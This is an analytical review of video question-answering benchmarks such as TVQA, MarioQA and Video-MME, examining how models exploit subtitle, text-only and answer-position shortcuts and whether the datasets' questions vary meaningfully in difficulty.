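It is possible to write questions that need two modalities, and Madvil and colleagues paid workers 60 cents each to do it. One of their methods was to keep an existing TVQA question and change the wrong options. "What does Phoebe do after saying she has only had six drinks?" could be answered from the frames alone because only the right option, that she puts food in her mouth, described something she does in the clip. The workers replaced some of the wrong options with things she does at other times in the clip, such as smiling and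 touching her necklace, so a viewer now has to know when she mentions the drinks.

Other workers checked the new questions and removed those that were unanswerable or needed only one modality, which left 150. MERLOT Reserve scored 41% on them, compared with 83% on the original validation questions. The sample is small, and some of the drop may come from unfamiliarity, because the model had trained on TVQA's easier options. Still, the Phoebe example suggests that TVQA's two-part format failed largely because of its distractors. Answering a question that includes the words "after saying she has only had six drinks" requires the dialogue only if the other options also happen in the clip.

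### One frame or many

The same reasoning applies to the number of frames. Lei and colleagues report that most TVQA questions depend on a moment shorter than 15 seconds, or up to 45 frames at their sampling rate of three per second. Many questions need far fewer. About 60% of TVQA questions use "when" to identify the moment, and some of these need only one frame, such as a question about the colour of Ross's shirt when he is talking to Phoebe. The other 40% use "after" or "before", so answering them should require knowing the order of two events. But if only one option describes something in the clip, a single frame that shows it gives the answer.

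Mun and colleagues counted fewer than 2% of MarioQA's questions as answerable from a single frame. Most of the game's events, such as stomping on an enemy, take several frames to identify. But the software that generated the questions checked only that the event in the question was unique, not whether the clip contained other plausible answers. If a clip shows just one kind of enemy, a program that sees one frame can probably name the enemy that Mario killed. The true share may therefore be higher.

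Two studies in 2022 examined how much models need more than one frame. One of them, *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, is by Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), three of TVQA's four authors. They first trained a model called Singularity on millions of captioned images and videos. They then trained it for each task on one randomly chosen frame per video, so it could not learn about movement or the order of events.

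Singularity was tested on three video question-answering datasets. MSRVTT-QA has 244,000 open-ended questions about 10,000 videos, ActivityNet-QA has 58,000 about 5,800 videos, and in MSRVTT-MC the model picks the best of five captions. Singularity was also tested on finding the right video for a description, using MSRVTT, DiDeMo and ActivityNet Captions. It was not tested on MovieQA, TVQA or MarioQA. The table compares Singularity with three other models that trained on more frames.

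| Model | Frames per video in training | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA | MSRVTT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 1 | 43.5% | 43.1% | 92.1% |
| MERLOT | 5 | 43.1% | 41.4% | 90.9% |
| All-in-one | 9 | 44.3% | not reported | 92.0% |
| JustAsk | 640 | 41.5% | 38.9% | not reported |

Singularity matched or beat most of its rivals, and Lei, Berg and Bansal concluded that these datasets have a "static appearance bias" towards objects and scenes that a still image can show. The "single frame" in the paper's title refers only to training. In the question-answering tests, Singularity was given 12 frames of each video, because predictions from one frame are often noisy. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can do well on these datasets without having learned about movement, but weaker evidence that one frame is enough to answer the questions. To test understanding of movement, Lei,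 Berg and Bansal proposed a new task: finding videos that match descriptions like "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", which leave out the object.

Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, asked what a video task requires beyond understanding a single image. Their "atemporal probe" picks the most useful frame from a video and passes only that frame to a model that already understands images and text. A randomly chosen frame may be blurred or show the wrong person, so a low score with it doesn't prove that a question needs several frames. Choosing the best frame gives a fairer estimate of how well a model can do with one image. However, the probe looks at more than one frame to make its choice, so a question answered correctly from the chosen frame may still require a search through the video.

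### Newer benchmarks and Video-Oasis

*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) applied tests of both kinds to 24,416 questions from 14 recent benchmarks, including Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema but not the three older datasets. Each test withholds part of the video from three models, and a question counts as a shortcut problem only if all three answer it correctly.

| Test | What the models had besides the question and options | Accuracy of the three models | Chance |
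|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | 33.5–36.2% | 25.6% |
| Transcript | The speech, converted to text by software | 45.9–47.6% | 24.9% |
| Summary | Captions of eight successive parts of the video | 42.6–45.0% | 25.6% |
| Centre frame | The middle frame | 40.2–43.0% | 25.6% |
| Shuffled frames | 128 frames in random order | 50.7–52.4% | 25.6% |
| Separate frames | 32 frames, which the model compares with the options one at a time | 31.4–32.8% | 25.6% |

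The transcript test covers only the questions whose videos have usable speech. Models given only the transcript did much better than the blind models, and they did best on Video-MME, where they scored 64.0% to 65.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same, 65.3%, on the full benchmark with the frames. Transcripts give away many answers in Video-MME, one of the most widely used benchmarks of the 2020s, much as subtitles did in TVQA in 2018.

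Lim and colleagues removed 13,084 questions (54%) that they described as solvable without visual input or temporal context, so a question had to meet only one of these conditions to be removed. A question failed the blind test only if all three models answered it correctly without visual input, and the weakest model got only 33.5% right, including lucky guesses. At most a third of the questions can therefore have failed that test, and the share that models can work out without visual input is probably nearer 11% to 14% after correction for guessing. The models did best with shuffled frames, which contain nearly everything in the video except the order of events. Many of the 13,084 questions therefore need the pictures but not their order.

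The summary test is also a debatable way to find shortcuts. Lim and colleagues argue that a question answerable from captions tests document understanding. But the captions come from the video, and a question about what someone did for three minutes may test video understanding well even if a written account could answer it. On EgoSchema, whose questions concern clips filmed from the wearer's point of view, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65.9% with the captions and 62.4% with the video. That may only mean that the captions were good and the model handled text better than video.

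The centre-frame and shuffled-frame tests are the most useful for deciding how many frames the questions need. The table shows the results of one model, Eagle2.5, on six of the benchmarks and the share of each benchmark's questions that Lim and colleagues removed.

| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | Centre frame | Shuffled frames | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 43.4% | 50.7% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
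| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 30.6% | 49.8% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| MVBench | 30% | 37.5% | 54.3% | 69.1% | 66.0% |
| LongVideoBench | 21.3% | 46.2% | 49.1% | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| TVBench | 33% | 37.0% | 39.9% | 42.6% | 45.3% |
| MINERVA | 20.0% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 39.2% | 31.9% |

Across all 14 benchmarks, Eagle2.5 scored 35.6% blind, 42.2% with the middle frame and 52.2% with shuffled frames. It still scored well over 60% with shuffled frames on Video-MME, EgoSchema and MVBench, so a model can do well on them with little sense of the order of events. On TVBench, which focuses on time and is unrelated to TVQA, Eagle2.5 scored only about six points higher with shuffled frames than blind. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% on TVBench with the frames in order, which suggests that many of the benchmark's questions depend on the sequence.

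The filtering left 11,332 questions, about half of which concern movement, tracking or the order of events. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 51.2% on the full set to 29.2% on the filtered set, where chance is 25.6%.

| Model | Accuracy on the remaining questions |
|---|---|
| Video-R1 (7B) | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.5% |
| Eagle2.5 (8B) | 34.5% |
| VideoAuto-R1 (8B) | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% |

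Gemini 2.5 Pro beat chance by 21 points, although Lim and colleagues describe the best models as performing barely above random guessing. It is also older than the Gemini models in the most recent blind tests. The low scores are partly a result of the method, because the filter removes questions that three models answered correctly. The remaining questions are bound to be harder for those models and others like them. The filter used both Eagle2.5 and VideoAuto-R1. It also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because models are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer.

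Lim and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had merely collected hard questions. They found 6,609 questions that three strong models all got wrong, and reported an overlap of only 44.6% between these and the 11,332. But even if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger one, it would cover only 58% of it, so 44.6% is most of the possible maximum unless they measured the overlap as a share of the smaller set. Their test for ambiguous questions flags a question if five models give five different answers. This is impossible when there are only four options, as in Video-MME, so the test can't flag any question there.

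A separate experiment supports their claim better. For 2,945 questions, they gave Eagle2.5 only the part of the video that annotators had marked as relevant. Its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the 1,060 questions the filter had kept, and from 78.0% to 80.8% on the 1,885 shortcut questions. The shortcut questions had less room for improvement, but even as a share of that room, their gain was about half as large. The questions the filter kept do depend more on finding the right moment, so the filter did more than select for difficulty.

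## Do models that are given the video still take shortcuts?

Current models score above 60% on some benchmarks from the text alone. Such scores show that the wording of the questions is often enough to pick the answers, but not that the models rely on it when they also have the video. Rawal, Matyasko and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multimodality in VideoQA Transformer Models by Impairing Modality Fusion*, point out that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a misleading pattern just because the dataset contains it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change what the model receives, or how it works, and see whether its answers change.

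Rawal and colleagues altered trained transformers, networks that repeatedly mix each piece of the input with the others and give each one a weight. They replaced the weights on the pieces of video with their average, so the model could no longer favour one frame or region over another. This lowered the accuracy of one model, FrozenBiLM, by less than 1% on MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA, while averaging the weights on the text lowered it by about 40%. On the five-option dataset NExT-QA, averaging the text weights reduced accuracy to chance, and averaging the video weights made hardly any difference. FrozenBiLM still received a blurred summary of the clip, so it may have used the rough appearance of the scene, but it didn't need information about where or when anything happened.

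### The modality importance score

Jean Park, Kuk Jin Jang and colleagues ran the most direct tests on TVQA in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*. They first had GPT-4 Turbo answer each question with the frames alone, with the subtitles alone and with both, and marked each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The video's importance score is the mark with both minus the mark with subtitles alone. The subtitles' score is the mark with both minus the mark with frames alone. They used the two scores to sort the questions into types.

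| Frames alone | Subtitles alone | Both | Video's score | Subtitles' score | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0 | 1 | Subtitle-biased |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | 0 | Video-biased |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | Needs both |
| Right | Right | Right | 0 | 0 | Answerable from either |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | Never answered |

A score can also be −1, when adding a modality turns a right answer into a wrong one. A question still counts as subtitle-biased if the model answers it correctly from the subtitles alone but gets it wrong when the frames are added.

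Park and colleagues applied this to samples of TVQA and AVQA and to LifeQA's test set. AVQA has 57,000 questions about the sounds that objects make, and its makers designed most of them to require both sight and hearing.

| Type of question | TVQA (1,019) | LifeQA (372) | AVQA (796) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle-biased | 22.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Video-biased | 33.9% | 33.6% | 11.7% |
| Answerable from either | 35.1% | 36.3% | 78.5% |
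| Needs both | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Never answered | 7.0% | 7.8% | 4.0% |

### Can a model fairly judge a dataset?

Several choices in the procedure make questions that need both modalities look rarer than they are. GPT-4 Turbo received only the subtitles and frames from the moment the question writer had marked, so it never had to find that moment, although TVQA's two-part questions were meant to require this. When a moment had more than ten frames, the team split it into parts and counted the answer as right if the model was right on any part. A model that guessed at random on each part would be marked right 36% of the time with two parts and 49% with three.

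Park and colleagues also left out a blind run, with only the questions, so any question GPT-4 Turbo could answer from its wording would count as answerable from either modality. RoBERTa's high blind accuracy on TVQA suggests that many of the 35.1% could be of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't hear the AVQA clips, so the team gave it a written label for the sound, such as "civil defense siren". Someone who reads that label hardly needs to see or hear the siren, so the 78.5% applies to an altered version of AVQA.

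The team checked the sorting by having four people each answer 197 TVQA questions. Where the people were unanimous, their results mostly matched the model's, and none of those questions needed both modalities. Over all the questions, agreement was only about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People could use the pictures to answer 8 of the 11 questions in that comparison that the model never answered. The model also used prior knowledge of the characters, although the prompt told it not to.

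Many of the questions fell into a different group when another model answered them. Of the TVQA questions classed as video-biased based on GPT-4 Turbo's answers, 69% stayed in that group when GPT-4o answered them and only 46% when Claude did. Most of the rest moved to the group answerable from either the video or the subtitles. Very few moved from video-biased to subtitle-biased or the reverse.

The score depends on the model as well as the dataset. If a model repeatedly answers a question correctly from the subtitles, the subtitles are probably enough, but if it fails with the frames, the frames may still contain the answer. The score is therefore a reasonable way to find questions that one modality can answer, but a poor way to count those that need two. On TVQA, its results broadly agree with what people managed with a single modality.

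### Wrong subtitles and wrong frames

Park and colleagues sorted the TVQA questions, then gave them to four video models: MERLOT Reserve, FrozenBiLM, Llama-VQA and MiniGPT4-Video. All except MiniGPT4-Video had been trained on TVQA. The researchers either kept a question's subtitles and replaced its frames with frames from another series, or kept the frames and replaced the subtitles. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

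| Type of question | Correct clip | Wrong frames | Wrong subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle-biased | 85.9% | 84.2% | 34.2% |
| Video-biased | 61.6% | 42.7% | 60.6% |
| Answerable from either | 84.9% | 79.6% | 53.4% |

On questions that could be answered from either the frames or the subtitles, wrong frames lowered the models' scores by about 5 points and wrong subtitles lowered them by about 32. The models took most of their answers from the subtitles, even though GPT-4 Turbo had found enough in the frames to answer the questions.

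The video-biased questions are a better test of answer bias, because the subtitles were not enough for GPT-4 Turbo to answer them. With frames from the wrong series, the models still scored 42.7%, while chance is 20%. Their margin over chance fell from about 42 points to 23, so more than half of it didn't depend on having the right frames. Wrong subtitles hardly changed the score on these questions, so most of the remaining margin presumably came from the questions and answer options. This is good evidence that models given the video still use clues in the wording.

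*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports a similar preference in models that process video, sound and text. All the models tested relied too much on text and did badly when the modalities conflicted.

Models from 2026 clearly use the video when a question offers no shortcut. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ClueProbe, a benchmark of questions without answer options about household and first-person videos. Ten models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 83% to 98% of the answerable questions correctly with the video and 24% to 42% without it. Every model's accuracy was at least 49.6 percentage points lower without the video.

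Even so, models often answer when there is nothing to see. With a black screen, Gemini 3.8 Flash declined to answer 43% of ClueProbe's questions and GPT-6.1 Terra 73%, while the three open models in that test declined at most 2.5%. One of the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave the same answer to one question, "guitar", whether it was shown the right video, the wrong one, a blank one or none. When the prompt allowed the models to guess or refuse, the two commercial models declined almost every question about a black screen. They could evidently detect that the evidence was missing, but they didn't always decline to answer without that prompt.

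### Accident videos that lower the score

A video can also make a model less accurate. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four traffic-accident benchmarks, both with 16 frames per video and with no frames.

| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | With video | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20.0% | 53.3% | 48.6% | −4.6 points |
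| VRU-Accident | 25.0% | 46.9% | 62.6% | 15.7 points |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.0% | 30.9% | 42.7% | 11.8 points |
| AccidentBench | 25.2% | 30.0% | 33.1% | 3.1 points |

All four models did worse on MM-AU with the video than without it, though one lost only a quarter of a percentage point. InternVL3.5 lost the most, falling from 60.3% to 50.9%. Sparse sampling doesn't explain the result, because the one model tested with more frames became less accurate at each step from 8 to 64 to 256.

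Every question in MM-AU is "What is the cause of the accident?", with four causes of other accidents as distractors. Because the question is always the same, a blind model can only compare the options. Korkut and colleagues attribute the high blind scores to repetition, since one form of answer is correct 234 times. This explanation is stronger if they counted only the 2,453 questions they tested, where 234 would be almost one in ten. In the whole dataset, 234 would be unremarkable, because there are 11,727 questions about 58 categories of accident, or about 200 per category.

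A negative visual gain shows that the frames changed some of the models' answers, more often for the worse than for the better. If the models had ignored the video, their scores would have stayed the same. These small models were apparently better at picking a likely-sounding cause than at seeing what caused a crash. The study didn't test people or larger models on MM-AU, so the footage may be adequate for answering the questions.

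Korkut and colleagues also trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on accident data. Its MM-AU accuracy with the video rose from 47.9% to 50.9%, still about four points below its blind accuracy. But MM-AU is an extreme case. On three general benchmarks, including Video-MME, the video raised the accuracy of all three models they tested by 12 to 26 points.

### Favouring an option by its position

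In *Addressing Blind Guessing*, Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) studied models that prefer answers because of their position in the list. They tested three 2023 models, Video-LLaMA, Video-LLaVA and SeViLA, on NExT-QA, STAR, Perception Test and Video-MME. To expose the preference, they made the questions impossible to answer by blacking out the frames, deleting the question, emptying the options or making all the options identical. A model with no preference should then choose each position about equally often.

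Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA strongly favoured the second option and rarely chose the later ones. SeViLA spread its choices almost evenly on NExT-QA. When its options were identical, it favoured the first, but only because its software takes the first option in a tie. The models chose a position more often when the right answer was moved there, so their position preferences didn't determine every answer.

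To correct the bias, Loginova and colleagues developed a method called BOLD, which doesn't require retraining the model.

1. It runs the model on a sample of questions with the video blacked out, then with the question deleted, then with the options emptied.
2. It combines the probabilities that the model gives each position in these three runs. This gives an estimate of the model's preference for each position.
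3. It divides the model's normal probability for each option by the preference for that option's position, and picks the highest result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the second option a probability of 0.40 and the fourth 0.30, but its preferences for those positions are 0.35 and 0.10. Dividing each probability by the preference for that position gives about 1.1 and 3.0, so the corrected answer is the fourth option.

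BOLD made the models' accuracy more even across positions but raised their overall accuracy only slightly. In a version that weights the three runs differently, the largest gain was for Video-LLaVA on STAR, from about 34.7% to 37.5%. The paper reports this as a 7.94% gain, measured relative to the old score. SeViLA's accuracy barely changed.

A model's preference for one answer position is a shortcut only if the dataset puts right answers there more often than elsewhere. If right answers are spread evenly across positions, the preference doesn't help the model and makes it miss some questions it could have answered. The bias is therefore more of a reason to doubt low scores than high ones. It also seems to have faded in newer models, since Piercy and colleagues found that shuffling the options hardly affected Gemini 3.6 Flash.

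Options could also help a model by suggesting where in the video to look. Piercy and colleagues tested this with three AI agents that search a video over many steps, showing them the options only when they had to choose. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was within 3.4 points of what the same agent scored when it saw the options from the start, so the options hardly guided the search.

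The answer options made more difference to the final answer. On EgoSchema, the agent Deep Video Discovery scored 73.8% when it had the options from the start and 75.0% when it got them at the end, but only about 25% when it had to write its own answer. Much of that drop comes from wording. When another model matched each written answer to the nearest option, 67.3% were right.

### Familiar recipes and false claims

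*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on REVEAL, a benchmark in which the text conflicts with the video.

One test uses cooking videos. The prompt describes a recipe in its usual order, such as beating eggs, cooking them and serving them, and then asks which action comes last in the video. The test keeps the prompt the same but rearranges the video's segments, replaces the video with a black screen, or uses an unrelated video. With the rearranged video, the model should answer based on the order shown on screen. With the other two, it should choose an option meaning that the video doesn't contain the answer.

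| | Rearranged | Black screen | Unrelated video | Errors that followed the usual recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 9.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 56.8% | 27.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 14.9% | 19.2% | 69.7% |

Most of the models' mistakes were answers the recipe implied, so they did use the text as a shortcut when the video contradicted it. How often they did so varied a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the video on most of the rearranged clips and usually detected unrelated ones, but it almost always answered from the recipe when the screen was black.

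In an earlier version of the paper, Sethuraman and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probabilities for the next word when it was given a real video and when it was given random noise. Their measure of the difference is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 1.98 with a neutral question and 0.10 with a question that contained a recipe, so replacing the video with noise made almost no difference once the prompt suggested an answer.

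Another REVEAL test pairs a video with a false statement from a supposed video expert and asks whether the statement is true. The statement may reverse an action, for example by describing someone pouring milk out of a bowl when they poured it in. People rejected 89.6% of the statements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models tested all scored below the 50% expected from random answers, from 25.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video to 48.1% for GPT-5-nano.

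Scores below 50% show that models lean towards agreeing, but not necessarily that they defer to an expert. A model that can't see whether someone is slicing or mincing has only the statement to go on. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow users' requests, gives better evidence of deference. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of the false statements before this training and 29.1% after it.

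Newer models are much less likely to accept wrong suggestions, at least when no expert is involved. On ClueProbe's answerable questions, GPT-6.1 Terra accepted a wrong answer suggested in the question 2.0% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.0%. But when a question presupposed an event that the video didn't show, such as a lamp going out, they accepted the false premise 46.7% and 40.7% of the time.

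### Is prior knowledge a shortcut?

It would be odd to penalise a model for using knowledge from outside the story, since people also need it to follow one. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a woman asks someone to stitch her up, and a viewer can infer that she is bleeding before seeing any blood. Heo and colleagues themselves counted working out causes as part of understanding a story, which requires knowing how people usually behave.

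This is a good answer to some of the findings. A model that infers from the dialogue that the woman is bleeding has understood the scene, even if it never used the pictures. So the many TVQA questions that can be answered from either the video or the subtitles don't prove that the dataset is flawed, and neither does the models' preference for subtitles on those questions. The same argument applies to part of the high blind accuracy on "why" questions.

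Some of ClueProbe's questions have answers that the video doesn't show but that visible clues narrow down, and a model gets credit for a guess if it presents it as one. On average, the ten models reached an answer that fitted the clues on 76.8% of these questions with the video and 47.6% without it, so they used both the video and prior knowledge. By default, they presented the answer as a guess on only 1.1% of the questions.

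Prior knowledge doesn't justify an answer that the video contradicts. When Sethuraman and colleagues played a video of a burning candle backwards, so that the wax rose and the candle rebuilt itself, a model described a candle melting normally. A model makes the same mistake if it gives the usual order of a recipe's steps when the video shows a different order. Knowing about traffic also doesn't help a model work out which accident happens in an MM-AU video it hasn't seen. And a model that favours the second option or the longest one isn't using knowledge about the world.

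Remembering a film is a harder case, because someone who knows *Titanic* by heart does understand its story. A question about that story can't distinguish them from someone who has just followed it for the first time. The difference shows only with an unfamiliar film, as when the models Ghermi and colleagues tested did far worse on amateur short films than on MovieQA.

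## Are the questions all about equally hard?

The second criticism made in 2019 was that the questions in these datasets vary too little in difficulty. Difficulty here can mean designed difficulty, the level a question gets from the rules for writing or sorting it, or measured difficulty, how often people or models get it wrong. Heo and colleagues proposed rules for designed difficulty but did not measure how hard the questions were to answer. Other teams' published accuracies for MarioQA and TVQA allow a rough check. In both datasets, the questions with the highest designed difficulty are not the ones most often answered incorrectly.

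### Three scales for difficulty

Heo and colleagues rate each question on three scales. Memory capacity is the length of video someone has to consider to answer. Logical complexity concerns the facts an answer requires and how they depend on one another. Its five levels come from SMILE, a Stanford project in which students write questions about their lessons. The third scale is the DIKW hierarchy (data, information, knowledge, wisdom), a common way of ranking what people see and know.

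| Level | Memory capacity | Logical complexity | DIKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One frame | Recalling a single fact | Data: people, objects, places, simple actions |
| 2 | A shot of less than about 10 seconds | Combining several independent facts | Information: emotions, situations, meaningful interactions |
| 3 | A scene of 1 to 3 minutes in one place | Combining facts that depend on their order in time | Knowledge: what several scenes and common sense add up to |
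| 4 | A sequence of scenes | Working out causes, as in "why" questions | Wisdom: applying that knowledge to new situations, including humour |
| 5 | The entire story | Imagining what did not happen | No fifth level |

In their *Friends* examples, "What does Ross have on his shoulder?" (a monkey) can be answered from one frame, while "Why is Ross having the locks replaced?" (he lost all his keys) needs a sequence of scenes. The example at the top of the logical scale is about what would have happened if Ross had not broken up with Rachel. Their answer is that the two would love each other forever, which the video cannot confirm.

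They then match the levels to stages of child development, using K. F. Collis's version of a theory by the psychologist Jean Piaget. The table shows the stage at which they think a child can first handle each level.

| Stage | Age | Memory capacity | Logical complexity | DIKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 6 | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 1 |
| 2 | 7 to 9 | Level 3 | | |
| 3 | 10 to 12 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
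| 4 | 13 to 15 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| 5 | 16 and over | | Level 5 | Level 4 |

Their worked example is "What did Joey and Chandler do at Ross house?" They rate it 3 for memory capacity because it concerns a whole scene, 2 for logical complexity, and 1 on the DIKW scale. Those ratings correspond to stages 2, 1 and 1. A question takes the highest stage, so this one is stage 2, and a child of seven to nine should be able to answer it.

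The scales allow 100 combinations of levels (5 × 5 × 4). Only two lead to stage 2, the one in the example and the same one with a logical complexity of 1, while 76 lead to stages 4 and 5. Every "why" question about a cause is at stage 4 or above, which means age 13 or over, including "Why is Monica visiting Chandler at work?" Many younger children could surely answer that they are going to look for houses together.

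Heo and colleagues write that the mapping for memory capacity "is not exactly distinct" and that Piaget's stages do not exactly match the DIKW scale. Children develop continuously, so no stage has a precise boundary in age or ability, and researchers still disagree about the highest stages. Heo and colleagues also thought that stages lasting about two years were too coarse for comparing machines. They did not have children or programs answer the questions, so the scheme is a proposal about what ought to be difficult.

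*StoryVideoQA* (2026), a large set of automatically generated questions about video stories, has a difficulty formula that gives higher scores to questions about shorter segments with fewer characters and locations, on the grounds that sparse evidence makes reasoning harder. Heo and colleagues instead give a higher difficulty level to questions about longer stretches. Both views are sensible, because it is hard to find a short moment in a long film and also hard to keep a long stretch in mind. Learning which effect is larger requires testing the questions.

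### Clips of similar length

Heo and colleagues sorted existing datasets by footage, using only memory capacity as the criterion. They placed MarioQA and TGIF-QA at the shot level and MovieQA and TVQA at the scene level, and they knew of no dataset that dealt with sequences.

The sorting suggests that the clips within each dataset are of similar length, but not that the questions are similarly hard. The shot level includes both recognising that someone is waving their hands and recognising that the wave means goodbye, and Heo and colleagues describe the difficulty of these two tasks as "clearly different".

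They also departed from their own definition of memory capacity, the length of video that a question requires, by sorting the datasets by the length of the clips supplied. Lei and colleagues found that most TVQA questions depend on a moment shorter than 15 seconds, so many would count as shot-level questions under that definition, and the one about the colour of Ross's shirt would need only a frame. MovieQA's average clip slightly exceeds the three-minute limit for a scene.

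TVQA's questions vary even more on the scale of logical complexity. Heo and colleagues associate "who", "what" and "where" with simple analysis (level 2), questions about the order of events with level 3, and "why" with level 4. About 79% of TVQA's questions begin with "what", "who" or "where", about 40% contain "before" or "after", and 10% begin with "why". By this measure, TVQA covers at least three of the five levels, and most of its questions are near the bottom of the scale.

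### MarioQA's three subsets

Of these datasets, MarioQA's design least fits the claim that the questions are all about equally hard, because Mun and colleagues built its three subsets to require increasingly hard reasoning about the order of events.

- **No temporal relationship** (78,297 examples). The question concerns an event that happens once in the clip and contains no phrase about time. An example of this form is "Where was the Green Koopa Troopa stomped?", a Koopa Troopa being a turtle-like enemy.
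- **Easy temporal relationship** (64,619 examples). The question includes a phrase about time, but the event it asks about still happens only once in the clip.
- **Hard temporal relationship** (44,841 examples). The clip contains other events of the same kind, which Mun and colleagues call distracting events, so the phrase about time has to identify the right one. In one clip Mario jumps three times, but the answer to "How many times did Mario jump after throwing a shell?" is two.

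The easy questions barely test reasoning about time. Suppose Mario eats a mushroom and then stomps on a Goomba, the only enemy he stomps on in the clip. The question "Which enemy did Mario stomp on after eating a mushroom?" has the same answer without its last four words. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that models can answer these questions without considering the order of events.

Some of the hard questions may have the same weakness. If the question is about Mario killing an enemy by stomping, any other killing in the clip counts as a distracting event. But if he killed the other enemy with a fireball, the words "by stomping" are enough to identify the right event, so the phrase about time is again unnecessary.

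Mun and colleagues trained several models on different mixtures of the subsets. The table gives results for the model with the best overall score, which processes the whole clip at once instead of focusing on particular moments.

| Subsets used in training | No temporal relationship | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No temporal relationship | 55.83% | 29.89% | 25.24% |
| No temporal relationship and easy | 65.62% | 74.27% | 61.35% |
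| All three | 66.47% | 75.10% | 68.89% |

In the top row, the model did 26 points worse on the easy questions than on those without a temporal relationship, although the easy ones require no more reasoning. It had never trained on a question containing a phrase about time, and it did worse than it would have by always giving the most common answer. Unfamiliar wording probably explains most of the drop, so the row is not good evidence of three well-chosen levels of difficulty.

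After training on all three subsets, the model scored 2.4 points higher on the hard questions than on questions with no temporal relationship, and higher still on the easy ones. The order was the same for all five video models that Mun and colleagues trained this way.

The size of the training set doesn't explain this. Mun and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 47,000 training examples for each mixture, and the model trained on all three subsets scored 54.49%, 60.83% and 61.50%, doing best on the hard questions. Differences in how often the most common answer is right don't explain it either. When the correction for guessing uses the most common answer as its baseline, the scores in the bottom row of the table become 46%, 63% and 49%.

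Mun and colleagues don't explain why the simplest questions are the hardest for their models. A phrase about time may make some questions easier by narrowing them down. For example, about 55,000 MarioQA questions involve counting, and it is easier to count Mario's jumps after he throws a shell than all his jumps in the clip. Mun and colleagues report accuracy by subset, not by type of question, so their results don't show whether this is the reason.

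MarioQA was designed with three levels of difficulty, but for models trained on all of it, scores on the levels were at most nine points apart and didn't follow the intended order. This doesn't prove that its questions are equally hard, since each level could contain both trivial and nearly impossible questions that happen to average out to similar scores.

### "Where" and "why" in TVQA

The first word of a TVQA question roughly indicates what the question asks. "What" questions make up about 56% of the dataset, and "why" and "how" questions together about 19%. The table shows how well Lei and colleagues' model answered each type when given only the marked moment. Both video columns represent the video as a list of detected objects.

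| First word | Share of questions | Video | Subtitles | Video and subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 55.6% | 47.44% | 62.29% | 66.05% |
| Where | 11.7% | 48.20% | 56.97% | 61.46% |
| Who | 11.6% | 34.68% | 68.33% | 67.99% |
| Why | 10.4% | 45.48% | 78.65% | 78.77% |
| How | 9.0% | 40.95% | 71.97% | 71.53% |

With subtitles, "why" questions were the easiest and "where" questions the hardest, almost 22 points apart. On Heo and colleagues' scale of logical complexity, "why" questions should be harder, because they require reasoning about causes, while "where" questions require only a simple analysis of facts. "Why" questions were also easier than "where" questions to guess from their wording, but only by about three points, which explains little of the difference.

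A better explanation is that television characters often talk about their reasons but seldom say which room they are in. When the model had the video but no subtitles, "where" questions went from the hardest type to the easiest, though only slightly easier than "what" questions, and "who" questions were clearly the hardest. Any ranking of question types by difficulty therefore holds only for a particular model with a particular input.

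Nobody has published human accuracy on TVQA by question type, but people recognise a setting such as a kitchen much more easily than a 2018 model could, so they may find "where" questions the easiest.

For TVQA, the charge is partly fair. More than half the questions start with "what", and few ask for a cause. But "what" questions can require different skills. "What are Leonard and Sheldon arguing about" requires following a conversation, whereas asking what Sheldon has in his hand requires finding an object.

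### MovieQA and the problem of floor scores

Mun and colleagues made the opposite complaint about MovieQA, that its questions are too hard to answer from the pictures, but the examples they print vary widely in difficulty. One asks whether a character gets the promised job (no), another when Harvey Milk was assassinated (1978), and another how Epps's wife shows her attitude to Patsey (by constantly humiliating and degrading her). Someone who knows San Francisco's history can answer the Milk question without the film, while the Patsey question requires judging behaviour over several scenes.

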